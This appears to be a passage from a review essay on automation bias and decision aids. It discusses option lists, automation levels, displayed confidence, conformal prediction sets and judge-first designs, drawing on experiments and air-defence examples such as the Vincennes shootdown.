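When the aid was wrong, people given a list of options did somewhat better than people given a single recommendation. But they still made much worse decisions on those occasions, even though they had alternatives in front of them, and only information support solved this problem.

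The full ranked list included every possible pairing, so it could mislead participants only by putting the pairings in the wrong order. Information support also displayed a set of pairings, but without a ranking. The result for the full ranked list suggests that people treated the top of the list much as they would have treated a recommendation. But ranking may not be the whole explanation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also point out that information support keeps the underlying data in view, whereas decision support may hide them. People with a ranked list may have lacked the facts they needed to see that the order was wrong.

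These two explanations call for different changes to the captain's screen. If ranking is the problem, the software should list the actions in a fixed order unrelated to merit, such as least to most forceful. If missing facts are the problem, a ranked list could be reasonably safe as long as each action came with the evidence for it. An experiment that varied the ranking and the facts separately could distinguish between the two explanations.

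Rovira and colleagues also found that wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to overreliance, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Making an aid more accurate can therefore make each remaining error more harmful.

A simple calculation shows when a recommendation is still worth having. Let p be the aid's reliability. Suppose a recommendation adds a benefit B, compared with information support, whenever the aid is right, and an extra loss C whenever it is wrong. The recommendation is better on average if:

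pB > (1 − p)C

At 80 percent reliability, recommending is justified as long as C is no more than four times as large as B. At 60 percent, the limit is one and a half times. If C stayed the same as aids improved, recommending would soon be justified. But the experiment suggests that C grows as reliability rises, because people check less. C can also be enormous from the start, for example if the error would lead the captain to shoot down an airliner.

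Reliable decision support also significantly shortened the time that Rovira and colleagues' participants took to choose a target. A captain who has ten minutes can read the evidence with little loss, but 20 seconds may be too short to read it and still respond. Information support protected people from wrong advice in this experiment, but that doesn't show it would protect someone who had no time to use it.

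### What a list can hide

A list can also mislead people by leaving options out. The captain might see "repeat the warning", "prepare to fire" and "fire", and never think of asking a nearby ship whether it recognises the aircraft. In a study of flight planning, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that an early suggestion from the computer narrowed people's search for alternatives. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the same risk for decision support in general, whose users may stop creating their own options.

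How much a list helps depends on whether people can find the right action when it isn't at the top. Suppose an aid's first choice is right 80 percent of the time, and the right action is in second or third place another 15 percent of the time. In the remaining 5 percent it isn't on the list. Let a be the share of right first choices that people keep, and b the share of right answers in second or third place that they find. If nobody finds an action that the list leaves out, then:

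accuracy = 0.80a + 0.15b

Someone who always takes the first choice scores 80 percent. The invented figures below show what happens when people use the rest of the list.

| How people use the list | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first choice | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Compare the options carefully | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| Compare them in a hurry | 95% | 20% | 79% |

People who reject 5 percent of right first choices must find about 27 percent of the right answers lower down just to break even. That may be easy with plenty of time, but spotting that the third action is better than the first means weighing at least two actions against the evidence. Under a deadline, people may reject enough right first choices to cancel out what they gain from the list. (Prediction sets are meant to deal with part of the omission problem.)

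A longer list leaves out fewer good actions but takes longer to compare. Three options make three pairs, and ten make 45. People look at the first few options and stop when one seems good enough, rather than comparing every pair, so the order matters more as the list grows.

Software can now produce options faster than a staff can read them. In its 2025 DASH exercises, the US Air Force had software generate many courses of action for military commanders. The system's speed and the share of its plans that experts judge viable are useful figures, but they don't measure how well a commander chooses from the list. If each of ten plans independently has a 90 percent chance of being viable, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is not. A commander who recognises the bad plan loses only a little time reading it, but one who can't recognise it may choose it, and a high average viability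 doesn't show which will happen. Viable plans can also differ greatly in how many people they put at risk. To find out whether commanders keep effective control, the Air Force would need to plant bad plans near the top of some lists in these exercises and count how often commanders choose them.

Designers can also show the answers of two separate aids side by side. If each aid is right 90 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, and their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer in 81 percent of cases and on the wrong one in 1 percent. They disagree in the other 18 percent. When they agree, the shared answer would be right almost 99 percent of the time, so a hurried person could accept it and spend the available time on the disagreements.

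The benefit shrinks quickly when the two aids make the same mistakes. If the second aid repeats 70 percent of the first one's errors, they agree on the wrong answer in 7 percent of all cases and disagree in only 6 percent. When they agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time, not much better than one aid alone. Two programs that read the same radar and rely on the same failed identification equipment could easily share this many errors. Their agreement would reassure the captain without adding much evidence, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a check.

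### Does more automation cost more when it fails?

Rovira and colleagues' results fit a broader claim that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. If this is right, designers could reduce the harm from errors just by giving the machine less to do. Manzey and colleagues tested the claim on 56 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and found that it matters a good deal which part of the work the machine takes over.

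When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while keeping the oxygen and other conditions within limits. A clock showed how long the fault had lasted, and the students also had two minor tasks to do. Fourteen students worked without an aid. The others each had one of three aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of recommended actions, and the third gave a diagnosis and a full response that the computer carried out once the student approved it. The students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges, which stayed visible for ten seconds at a time.

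The researchers had trained the students for several hours and warned them to check every diagnosis. In the main part of the experiment, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

| Support | Gave a wrong diagnosis when the aid was wrong | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 | Longer than with any aid |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 28.3 seconds |
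| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 | 28.5 seconds |
| Diagnosis and automatic response after approval | 5 of 14 | 20.9 seconds |

The three aids did not differ significantly in how often students followed the wrong diagnosis. With only 14 people in each group and one wrong diagnosis per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 or 30 percentage points. But the result also makes sense, because all three aids displayed the wrong diagnosis, and a student who accepted it would order the wrong repair with or without a list of actions.

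Of the 14 students without an aid, who had the same gauges, 13 found the right fault. Many students with an aid also opened the gauges, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation straight after each student's decision about the wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had checked and seen. The results suggested that some people followed the wrong diagnosis because they checked too little, some because they saw the contradiction and discounted it, and some because they looked at the readings without processing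 them properly. Showing evidence beside a recommendation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use the evidence. The unaided students had to use the gauges to reach any diagnosis, while those with the aid could treat looking at them as a routine step before pressing a button.

Even so, the diagnosis aids were useful. When the aids were right, students who had one identified nearly all faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for students working alone. When the aids were wrong, 57 percent of the students who had one still got the answer right, compared with 93 percent of those working alone. On these figures, an aid would increase the total number of correct diagnoses if it were right more than about 80 percent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all errors are equally serious and that people would check an aid that is right 80 percent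 of the time no more carefully than the students checked these.

Onnasch and colleagues tested this more widely in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a reasonable sample of the research. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so Onnasch's team ranked the designs within each experiment from least to most automated and from worst to best performance. They then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

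The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so people usually did better with more automation when it worked. They tended to do worse with more automation after it broke down and they had to take over, with an average of −0.34. Their awareness of the situation also tended to get worse with more automation, with an average of −0.29. Awareness is the closest of these measures to overreliance because it included cases where people followed wrong advice, but the results were mixed. Of the 11 experiments that reported it, five found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

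The meta-analysis is best known for a stronger claim, that the danger is greatest when the machine begins to select actions. This bears directly on the choice between status displays and recommendations. The researchers drew this conclusion from six experiments that compared designs that only analyse information with designs that select an action. In these experiments, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

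That number appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin. The other four do not seem to have measured how people coped with a complete breakdown. One of the two is the life-support experiment, and its results do not show that the danger begins when an aid goes from diagnosing faults to recommending actions. When the students went back to manual control, those who had used the diagnosis aid and those who had also received recommended actions both kept conditions within limits better than they had at the start. Only the group that had stopped practising the actions, because the computer carried them out, did slightly worse, and Manzey and colleagues describe even that evidence as weak.

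A breakdown is also a different problem from a wrong recommendation. People know they must take over when the aid stops working, but they may no longer be able to. If it gives bad advice, even people with the skill to act without it may not realise they need to. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues are better evidence on bad advice, and all three favour the design that left the choice of action to the person.

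Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by studying the complex systems themselves. A student watching five subsystems has a simpler task than a ship's crew with many aircraft on radar, several people talking and a commander to answer to. The objection weakens any claim about how much a status display would reduce errors on a real ship. It weakens less the narrower point that people can look straight at contradictory evidence and still follow the machine, since a busier setting is unlikely to make this rarer.

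### Showing the evidence for each explanation

The captain's problem resembles a real one from July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The US Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), whose work included designing a decision aid for the officers in charge of a ship's air defence.

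Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) analysed how a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer make decisions together. When the officers were working out what was happening, 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to situations they had met before, and 12 percent involved building a new explanation to fit the events. In 94 percent of cases, they chose what to do by recognising the tactic that the rules of engagement called for. Far less often, they worked out a strategy from previous experience.

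These figures are a problem for option lists. If experienced officers usually know what to do once they have decided what the aircraft is, a list of actions makes them compare options they would not otherwise compare, when they have little time. It also doesn't help them with the harder question of whether they have identified the aircraft correctly. An officer who mistakes an airliner for an attacker may choose the right tactic for an attacker and use it against the airliner.

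The TADMUS team therefore gave much of the screen to the situation. One window showed the history of an aircraft's movements, and another compared its behaviour with what is normal for different types of aircraft. A third set out the evidence for and against each explanation of the aircraft's intent, so that an officer who believed an attack was under way would also see the evidence against it. The aid went beyond showing the situation, though, with a window for managing responses and a list of aircraft in order of priority. The priority list has the same weakness as a ranked list of actions, because an officer with little time will look at the aircraft near the top and may never reach the others.

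A small calculation shows why evidence that doesn't fit can matter so much. Suppose the aircraft is in a busy civilian air corridor, where an unknown aircraft is 20 times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. Silence on the radio is three times as likely from an attacker, and a course towards the ship is twice as likely. An airliner leaving a nearby airport is five times as likely as an attacker to be climbing. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in favour of an airliner are:

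20 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 5 ≈ 17 to 1

This makes an airliner about 94 percent likely. Now suppose the crew wrongly believe the aircraft is descending, and that an attacker is five times as likely to be descending as an airliner. The odds fall to 20 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5, or about 0.67 to 1, which makes an airliner only 40 percent likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how one wrong reading can reverse the conclusion. A captain who sees only the label "hostile" can't tell that it depends on that reading. If the display shows each piece of evidence separately, the captain can ask someone to check the altitude again.

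In 2023, Miller, a computer scientist, argued more generally that decision aids should help people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and then explaining it. An explanation attached to a recommendation mostly gives people reasons to agree. Miller's proposed aid would show the evidence for and against each possibility, including the one the person already favours. The captain, for example, could choose "airliner", "military aircraft on patrol" and "attacker", and see which observations fit each.

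Listing the evidence for and against each explanation has some of the same weaknesses as a status display. If the altitude data is wrong, the list will be wrong too, and the error may look like a plain fact. The software also has to decide how strongly each observation supports each explanation, and a column with six points in favour and one against is very nearly a recommendation. Leaving out a total doesn't prevent this, because people in a hurry may count the points themselves, even when the one against should outweigh the others.

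Time is a harder problem, because checking three explanations against six observations gives the captain 18 judgements to read. At two seconds each, they would take 36 seconds, more than half of the Patriot crew's minute. Designers can shorten the display by showing only the observations that favour one explanation over another. In the captain's case, the climb would then stand out because the facts that fit all three explanations would be gone. But the software has to choose the observations before the captain sees any of them, and if it gives the altitude too little weight, it will remove the one reading that could have exposed the mistake.

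## Does showing how uncertain the aid is help people catch its errors?

Many aids calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and designers can display that figure beside a label such as "hostile". This should help a hurried person decide which answers to accept and which to spend their limited time checking. In experiments, people rely on an aid more when its displayed confidence is high. But they make better decisions only if they can do something useful about the doubtful cases, and under a deadline they often can't.

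### Calibration and average reliability

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To check it, a developer groups an aid's answers by their stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. These invented results are for two aids, with 100 answers in each row:

| Stated confidence | Right answers, well-calibrated aid | Right answers, overconfident aid |
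|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 70 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and hit rate, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. It is zero for the well-calibrated aid and 15 percentage points for the overconfident one.

To help people find errors, a confidence figure has to vary from case to case as well as match the hit rate. The well-calibrated aid is right in 225 of 300 cases, or 75 percent. If it attached 75 percent to all 300 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but people would have the same reason to doubt an answer from the bottom row as one from the top. A single figure printed in the manual, though accurate, would have the same problem.

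### Confidence in the case at hand

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, partly blame automation bias on this use of averages. They tested whether continually updated information about an aid's confidence would help 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half of the pilots received these updates, while the other half knew only the aid's overall reliability.

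The pilots who saw updated confidence figures for the aid had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. In Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing study, pilots had followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A low confidence figure may give a pilot a reason to trust that feel over the aid's advice.

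Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people can sensibly adjust how much they rely on a model without making better decisions. Their 72 online participants used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50 and 100 percent, so the model was 75 percent accurate overall but close to guessing on some cases and nearly always right on others.

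Participants who did not see the model's confidence figures used its predictions about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the figures used the predictions significantly more often when confidence was above 80 percent, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60 percent. Yet their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who did not see the figures. Seeing the figures mostly led people to accept high-confidence predictions, and did little to help them replace low-confidence ones.

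Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for the participants and the model. Participants working alone were right 65 percent of the time and were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. They could see from a low confidence figure that the model might be wrong, but their own answers were no better.

A simple calculation shows when a confidence figure can help. Suppose a case has two possible answers, and that the aid and the person make independent errors. The aid is right with probability c and the person with probability h. If they disagree, the odds that the aid is right are:

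c(1 − h) / ((1 − c)h)

The person should therefore follow the aid when c is greater than h. Suppose an aid is 95 percent sure in half of its cases and 55 percent sure in the rest, and a person working alone is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of case. The person should follow the aid when it is 95 percent sure and use their own judgment otherwise. They will then be right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the aid alone. If hurrying cuts the person's own accuracy to 55 percent, this gain disappears, even though the aid's confidence figures are as accurate as before.

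Zhang and colleagues did not test this effect of hurrying. They made participants wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction, to encourage attention. In a follow-up with nine people, they replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. The chart did not lead people to rely on the model more when it was more confident, and it did not improve accuracy.

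### Choosing an action when one error is worse

The calculation above assumes that the person has to name the right answer, but often they only have to choose an action. A probability can then be useful even to someone with no independent opinion. Weather forecasts are an example, because taking a precaution is often a much smaller burden than the loss it prevents.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 simulated winter days, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is therefore the better choice on average whenever:

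probability of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000

This means salting when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,200 on average, even if a forecast low of 35°F, three degrees above freezing, makes salting look unnecessary.

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students decided whether to salt roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. A recommendation on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but students who received it with the probability did best. Larger forecast errors made students with ordinary forecasts reluctant to act, and seeing probabilities reduced this reluctance.

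The same reasoning applies to firing at an aircraft. If wrongly firing is twice as harmful as wrongly holding fire, the crew should fire only when the aircraft is more than 67 percent likely to be hostile. An aid that shows a calibrated probability lets the commander set this threshold and change it when civilian aircraft are nearby, whereas one that shows only a label applies a threshold hidden in its software.

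LeClerc's students had much easier conditions than such a commander. They worked at their own pace and saw the actual temperature after every decision, so they could learn what a 20 percent chance meant in practice. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) adds that it is unclear whether everyone can use such probabilities equally well.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

Someone watching several systems may have no time to read a percentage. A graded alarm shows a colour instead, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Engineers usually set ordinary alarms to go off on weak evidence so that they miss few real events. This produces many false alarms, which people may learn to ignore. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

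In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested whether grading would help 60 people running a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system assessed a new container every eight seconds, and participants had to decide whether to repair it. They also had 15 seconds to calculate each order for chemicals, so time spent on one task left less for the other.

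Half of the participants had an ordinary alarm. The others had a system that split the same number of alerts into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms for every 100 containers. Fourteen of the red alarms were correct. Some participants in each group could check an alert by opening a picture of the container and counting the marks on it.

| | Ordinary alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
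| Repaired the container, when checking was impossible | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked the container, when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired it without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people could not check, those with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions about the containers. When they could check, both groups made equally few. People with graded alarms completed more correct orders in either case. This is good evidence that graded uncertainty can help under a heavy flow of cases, because it let people focus where it was most useful.

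The percentages imply about 63 checks per 100 containers with ordinary alarms and 54 with graded ones. With graded alarms, people made nine fewer checks but acted on about ten red alarms without checking them. If they chose which red alarms to check at random, about one of those ten was false. That is reasonable when acting on a false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair, but it may be terrible when it leads to the loss of an airliner.

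Grading the warnings also shifted the cry-wolf effect to amber warnings instead of removing it. People who could not check acted on fewer than a third of these, so they could easily have missed a serious problem that first appeared as amber.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no overall benefit from a third alert level. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants kept a cursor on target to simulate flying while watching for conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. In the first experiment, adding the third level, an amber alert, increased tracking error by about 7 percent. It also slowed responses to conflicts when tracking was difficult but sped them up when tracking was easy. In the second, amber alerts made pilots worse at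 detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a test of likelihood alarms, because the alert levels corresponded to different distances between aircraft. But the levels also indicated how likely a conflict was. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, 81 percent of red alerts were real conflicts, compared with 48 percent of amber alerts and 28 percent of cases with no alert.

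A more convincing explanation for the different results is that amber signals were easier to check in the chemical plant, where one quick look at the picture settled the question. Wickens and Colcombe's amber alerts marked aircraft on course to pass three or four miles away, right around the limit for a conflict. These were the hardest cases, and the alerts did not make them any easier for the pilots, who had to judge them by eye while flying.

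### How well do language models express their confidence?

Alarm designers can test a fixed set of signals, but a language model can express confidence in many ways, including a percentage, a hesitant phrase or a long explanation that sounds authoritative. Its training may also have discouraged it from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, even a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right improves the expected score.

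Models that reason at length before answering seem to be better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Extra reasoning takes time, so an aid that has to answer in seconds may lose some of this improvement. An organisation would also have to test calibration on its own cases, and again whenever it changed the model.

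Users may misread a model's confidence even when the model can estimate it well. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that language models calculated internally for their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in that experiment are now old, but better models will not necessarily stop readers from mistaking length for knowledge.

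An aid's displayed confidence can also affect how confident people are in themselves. Li and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this persisted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether the answers were right weakened the effect. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people used their own uncertainty to decide when to defer to the system. If an overconfident aid makes its users overconfident too, their uncertainty becomes a less useful guide to when to defer.

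### Building a prediction set

A prediction set shows uncertainty through the length of its list of possible answers, which is short when the evidence clearly favours one answer and longer when it does not. Designers build the set to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, but the lists in the experiments on battlefield decisions had no such statistical guarantee.

One common method is split conformal prediction. It starts with a trained model and a separate batch of calibration cases, which developers did not use in training and whose true answers they know. With 99 calibration cases and a 10 percent error target, the method works like this:

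1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true answer from one. The resulting score is low if the model favoured the true answer and high if it nearly ruled it out.
2. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest. The rank comes from multiplying 0.90 by 100, which is one more than the number of cases. Suppose this score is 0.82.
3. For a new case, list every answer that would have a score of 0.82 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.18.

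If the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the two answers at 0.55 and 0.25.

To see why this works, imagine adding the score of the new case's true answer to the 99 existing scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true answer. With α as the error target, the guarantee is:

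probability that the set contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α

The method does not need the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are usually longer and less useful.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average taken partly over the different batches of calibration cases that could have been used. An aid built from one batch of 99 cases will typically include the right answer between about 83 and 95 percent of the time. A larger batch narrows this range.

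It is also an average over all the cases the aid handles. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 radar contacts are routine, and the set contains the right answer for 94 percent of them. The other 100 are unusual, and the set contains the right answer for only 54 percent. The overall rate is 90 percent, even though the set leaves out the right answer for 46 of the 100 unusual contacts, which matter most.

Developers can calibrate separately for each type of case, but they need at least nine calibration examples of each type for a 10 percent error target and at least 99 for a 1 percent target. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by listing every possible answer. A navy, for example, may have recordings of thousands of airliners but almost none of real attacks on its ships.

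Users can also misread the length of the list. The 90 percent guarantee applies to lists of all lengths taken together, not to each length separately, so an answer that appears alone is not necessarily 90 percent likely to be right. In the example, if the model spreads its probability evenly over six answers, each gets less than the 0.18 needed to qualify, and the list is empty. An empty list would mean that the model had no strong candidate, but a captain in a hurry might think it meant there was no threat.

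### What people do with a prediction set

In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee. Both kinds of list contained the right answer at the promised rate, so the advantage probably came from the varying length of the conformal sets. People have fewer unlikely options to compare when the list is short, and they can tell from a long list that the case is difficult.

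An image-labelling experiment by Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results. It compared three displays, which showed a conformal set, a single prediction or a fixed number of top predictions. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal sets helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small. But unfamiliar cases often produce large sets, which are hard to use under a deadline.

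Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) tested both rules with 2,751 participants, who were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to keep people in charge, because the rule that improved accuracy also gave people less authority.

As with rejecting a single recommendation, letting people choose an answer outside the set improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the set contains the right answer in 90 percent of cases. When the set omits the right answer, people find it 20 percent of the time, but when the set contains it, they leave the set and lose the right answer 5 percent of the time. Letting them leave the set then lowers their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, because they gain 2 points and lose 4.5.

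That calculation assumes that the set contains the right answer as often as promised. If it does so only 50 percent of the time in an emergency, people who must choose from it can be right at most half the time, even if they see its mistakes. If people still found and lost right answers at the same rates when leaving the set, letting them leave would raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A strict rule could therefore do much better in routine testing but take away people's only means of correcting the aid in a crisis. One compromise would be to require a separate, deliberate step to leave the set, which might discourage people from leaving casually while still letting them leave when necessary.

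### Displayed uncertainty when time is short

Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, gave expert air defence operators a few minutes to identify objects from uncertain sensor data. Operators who saw a display of the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification than those who did not. They took no longer and did not report a heavier workload.

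But they also classified more objects as hostile or suspect and gave objects higher priority. The researchers suggested that experts who see uncertainty may assume the worst when safety is at stake. That could protect a ship from a disguised attacker, but it could also make the crew more likely to shoot down an airliner with faulty equipment.

*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* describes a similar preference for caution among participants choosing helicopter landing sites in mountainous terrain. Neither time pressure nor the display of uncertainty changed how accurately they chose. But when two sites were equally good, people who saw the uncertainty more often avoided the uncertain site, even though this meant accepting a worse landing distance.

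In both experiments, the display changed what people preferred without clearly making them better at finding errors. A helicopter pilot can usually stay safe by avoiding uncertain ground, but an air-defence officer has no equally obvious safe choice. It may therefore help to show which possibilities remain and how likely each one is. "Attacker 55 percent, airliner 40 percent" gives the crew a specific alternative to check, whereas a blurred symbol or the word "uncertain" leaves them to imagine the worst.

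The pilots and plant operators who benefited from displayed uncertainty also had to act quickly. Unlike the air-defence crew, they could check their doubts almost at once, the pilots by feeling how the aircraft responded and the operators by opening a picture. Uncertainty displays can therefore help people who must act fast, but they seem to work best when those people can quickly test their doubts.

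### When an emergency is unlike the calibration cases

An aid is calibrated for a particular mix of cases, and an emergency can change the mix. Suppose an aid labels a radar track "missile" on evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. If the developers calibrated it on exercises in which half of the tracks were missiles, the label is right about 95 percent of the time. In a war where only 5 percent of tracks are missiles, the odds are:

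20 × 5/95 ≈ 1.05 to 1

The label is now right only about 51 percent of the time, but the screen still shows 95 percent. The aid has received no false data, and the missiles and aircraft look exactly as they did in the exercises. The Patriot's loose criteria were similarly designed for conditions that didn't match those it faced, which would make any confidence figure misleading.

If someone knows the new mix, they can correct the figure with the same arithmetic. Correcting it is harder when the meaning of the evidence has changed. For example, silence from an aircraft's identification equipment may be a good sign of an enemy in peacetime exercises, but a poor one after a week in which friendly equipment has often failed. Correcting the figure is harder still when the object is of an entirely new kind. Many models divide all their probability among the answers their developers listed, so a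 model may give 98 percent to the closest answer even when none is right.

Conformal sets have the same weakness, because their guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. When they don't, the sets may still be useful, as they were on the unfamiliar images in Dongping Zhang's experiment, but the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies.

People are likely to rely on the aid most in unprecedented situations, because these are new to them too. Pilots facing icing suffered most from wrong advice when they did not know what kind of ice they had met. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when an aid's performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. Someone who has only the aid's own confidence figure has little to base that adjustment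 on.

One response is to recalibrate during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method that adjusts prediction sets after every case. It raises or lowers the working error target, α, according to whether the last set missed the right answer:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 percent and γ set to 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Lowering α tends to make later sets longer. Over a long run, the average error rate returns to the target even if conditions change.

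This could work well for a hospital that confirms hundreds of diagnoses a week, but it would do little for a missile crew. After five misses in a row, α would have fallen only from 10 to 5.5 percent, and the crew may not learn of even one miss until after they have fired.

Designers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs before anyone knows the right answer. The software measures how different a new case is from its training data and, if the difference is large enough, shows a warning in place of a confidence figure. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano envisage a related display for soldiers that would pair a threat assessment with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to gaps in what the algorithm has learned.

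A detector of this kind has its own cry-wolf problem. Suppose it flags 80 percent of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. The number of flags per 1,000 cases then depends heavily on the conditions:

| | Unfamiliar cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| Unprecedented emergency | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

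In routine work, operators would learn to ignore the flag because it is almost always a false alarm. They would still be in the habit of ignoring it when an emergency came and it was nearly always right. A sudden rise in the share of cases flagged, from about 5 percent to more than 40 percent, is therefore a better warning than any single flag. A supervisor could respond to that rise by removing the confidence figures from the whole crew's screens, so that operators would not have to decide in the middle of an engagement whether to believe a particular flag.

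## Does making people judge first reduce overreliance, and does it hold when time is short?

People can use a confidence figure to judge when to doubt an aid, but they can still accept its answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing is any interface step meant to interrupt this acceptance. The best-known kind is the judge-first design, in which a person records a judgement before seeing the aid's advice. In several experiments, cognitive forcing has cut overreliance by about a quarter. It has seldom made final decisions more accurate, and it takes time that people in a hurry may not have.

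### How cognitive forcing works

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI decision aids. The paper starts from the theory that people mostly think in shortcuts and only sometimes deliberately. Someone who uses an aid all day forms a general opinion of it and acts on that, rarely weighing each piece of advice. Adding explanations may not help, because people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the aid is competent.

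| Form of forcing | What the person does | Cost when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Records an answer, then sees the advice and may change the answer | The person must work through the case before getting any help |
| Asking for advice | Clicks to see the advice | Opening and reading it takes time |
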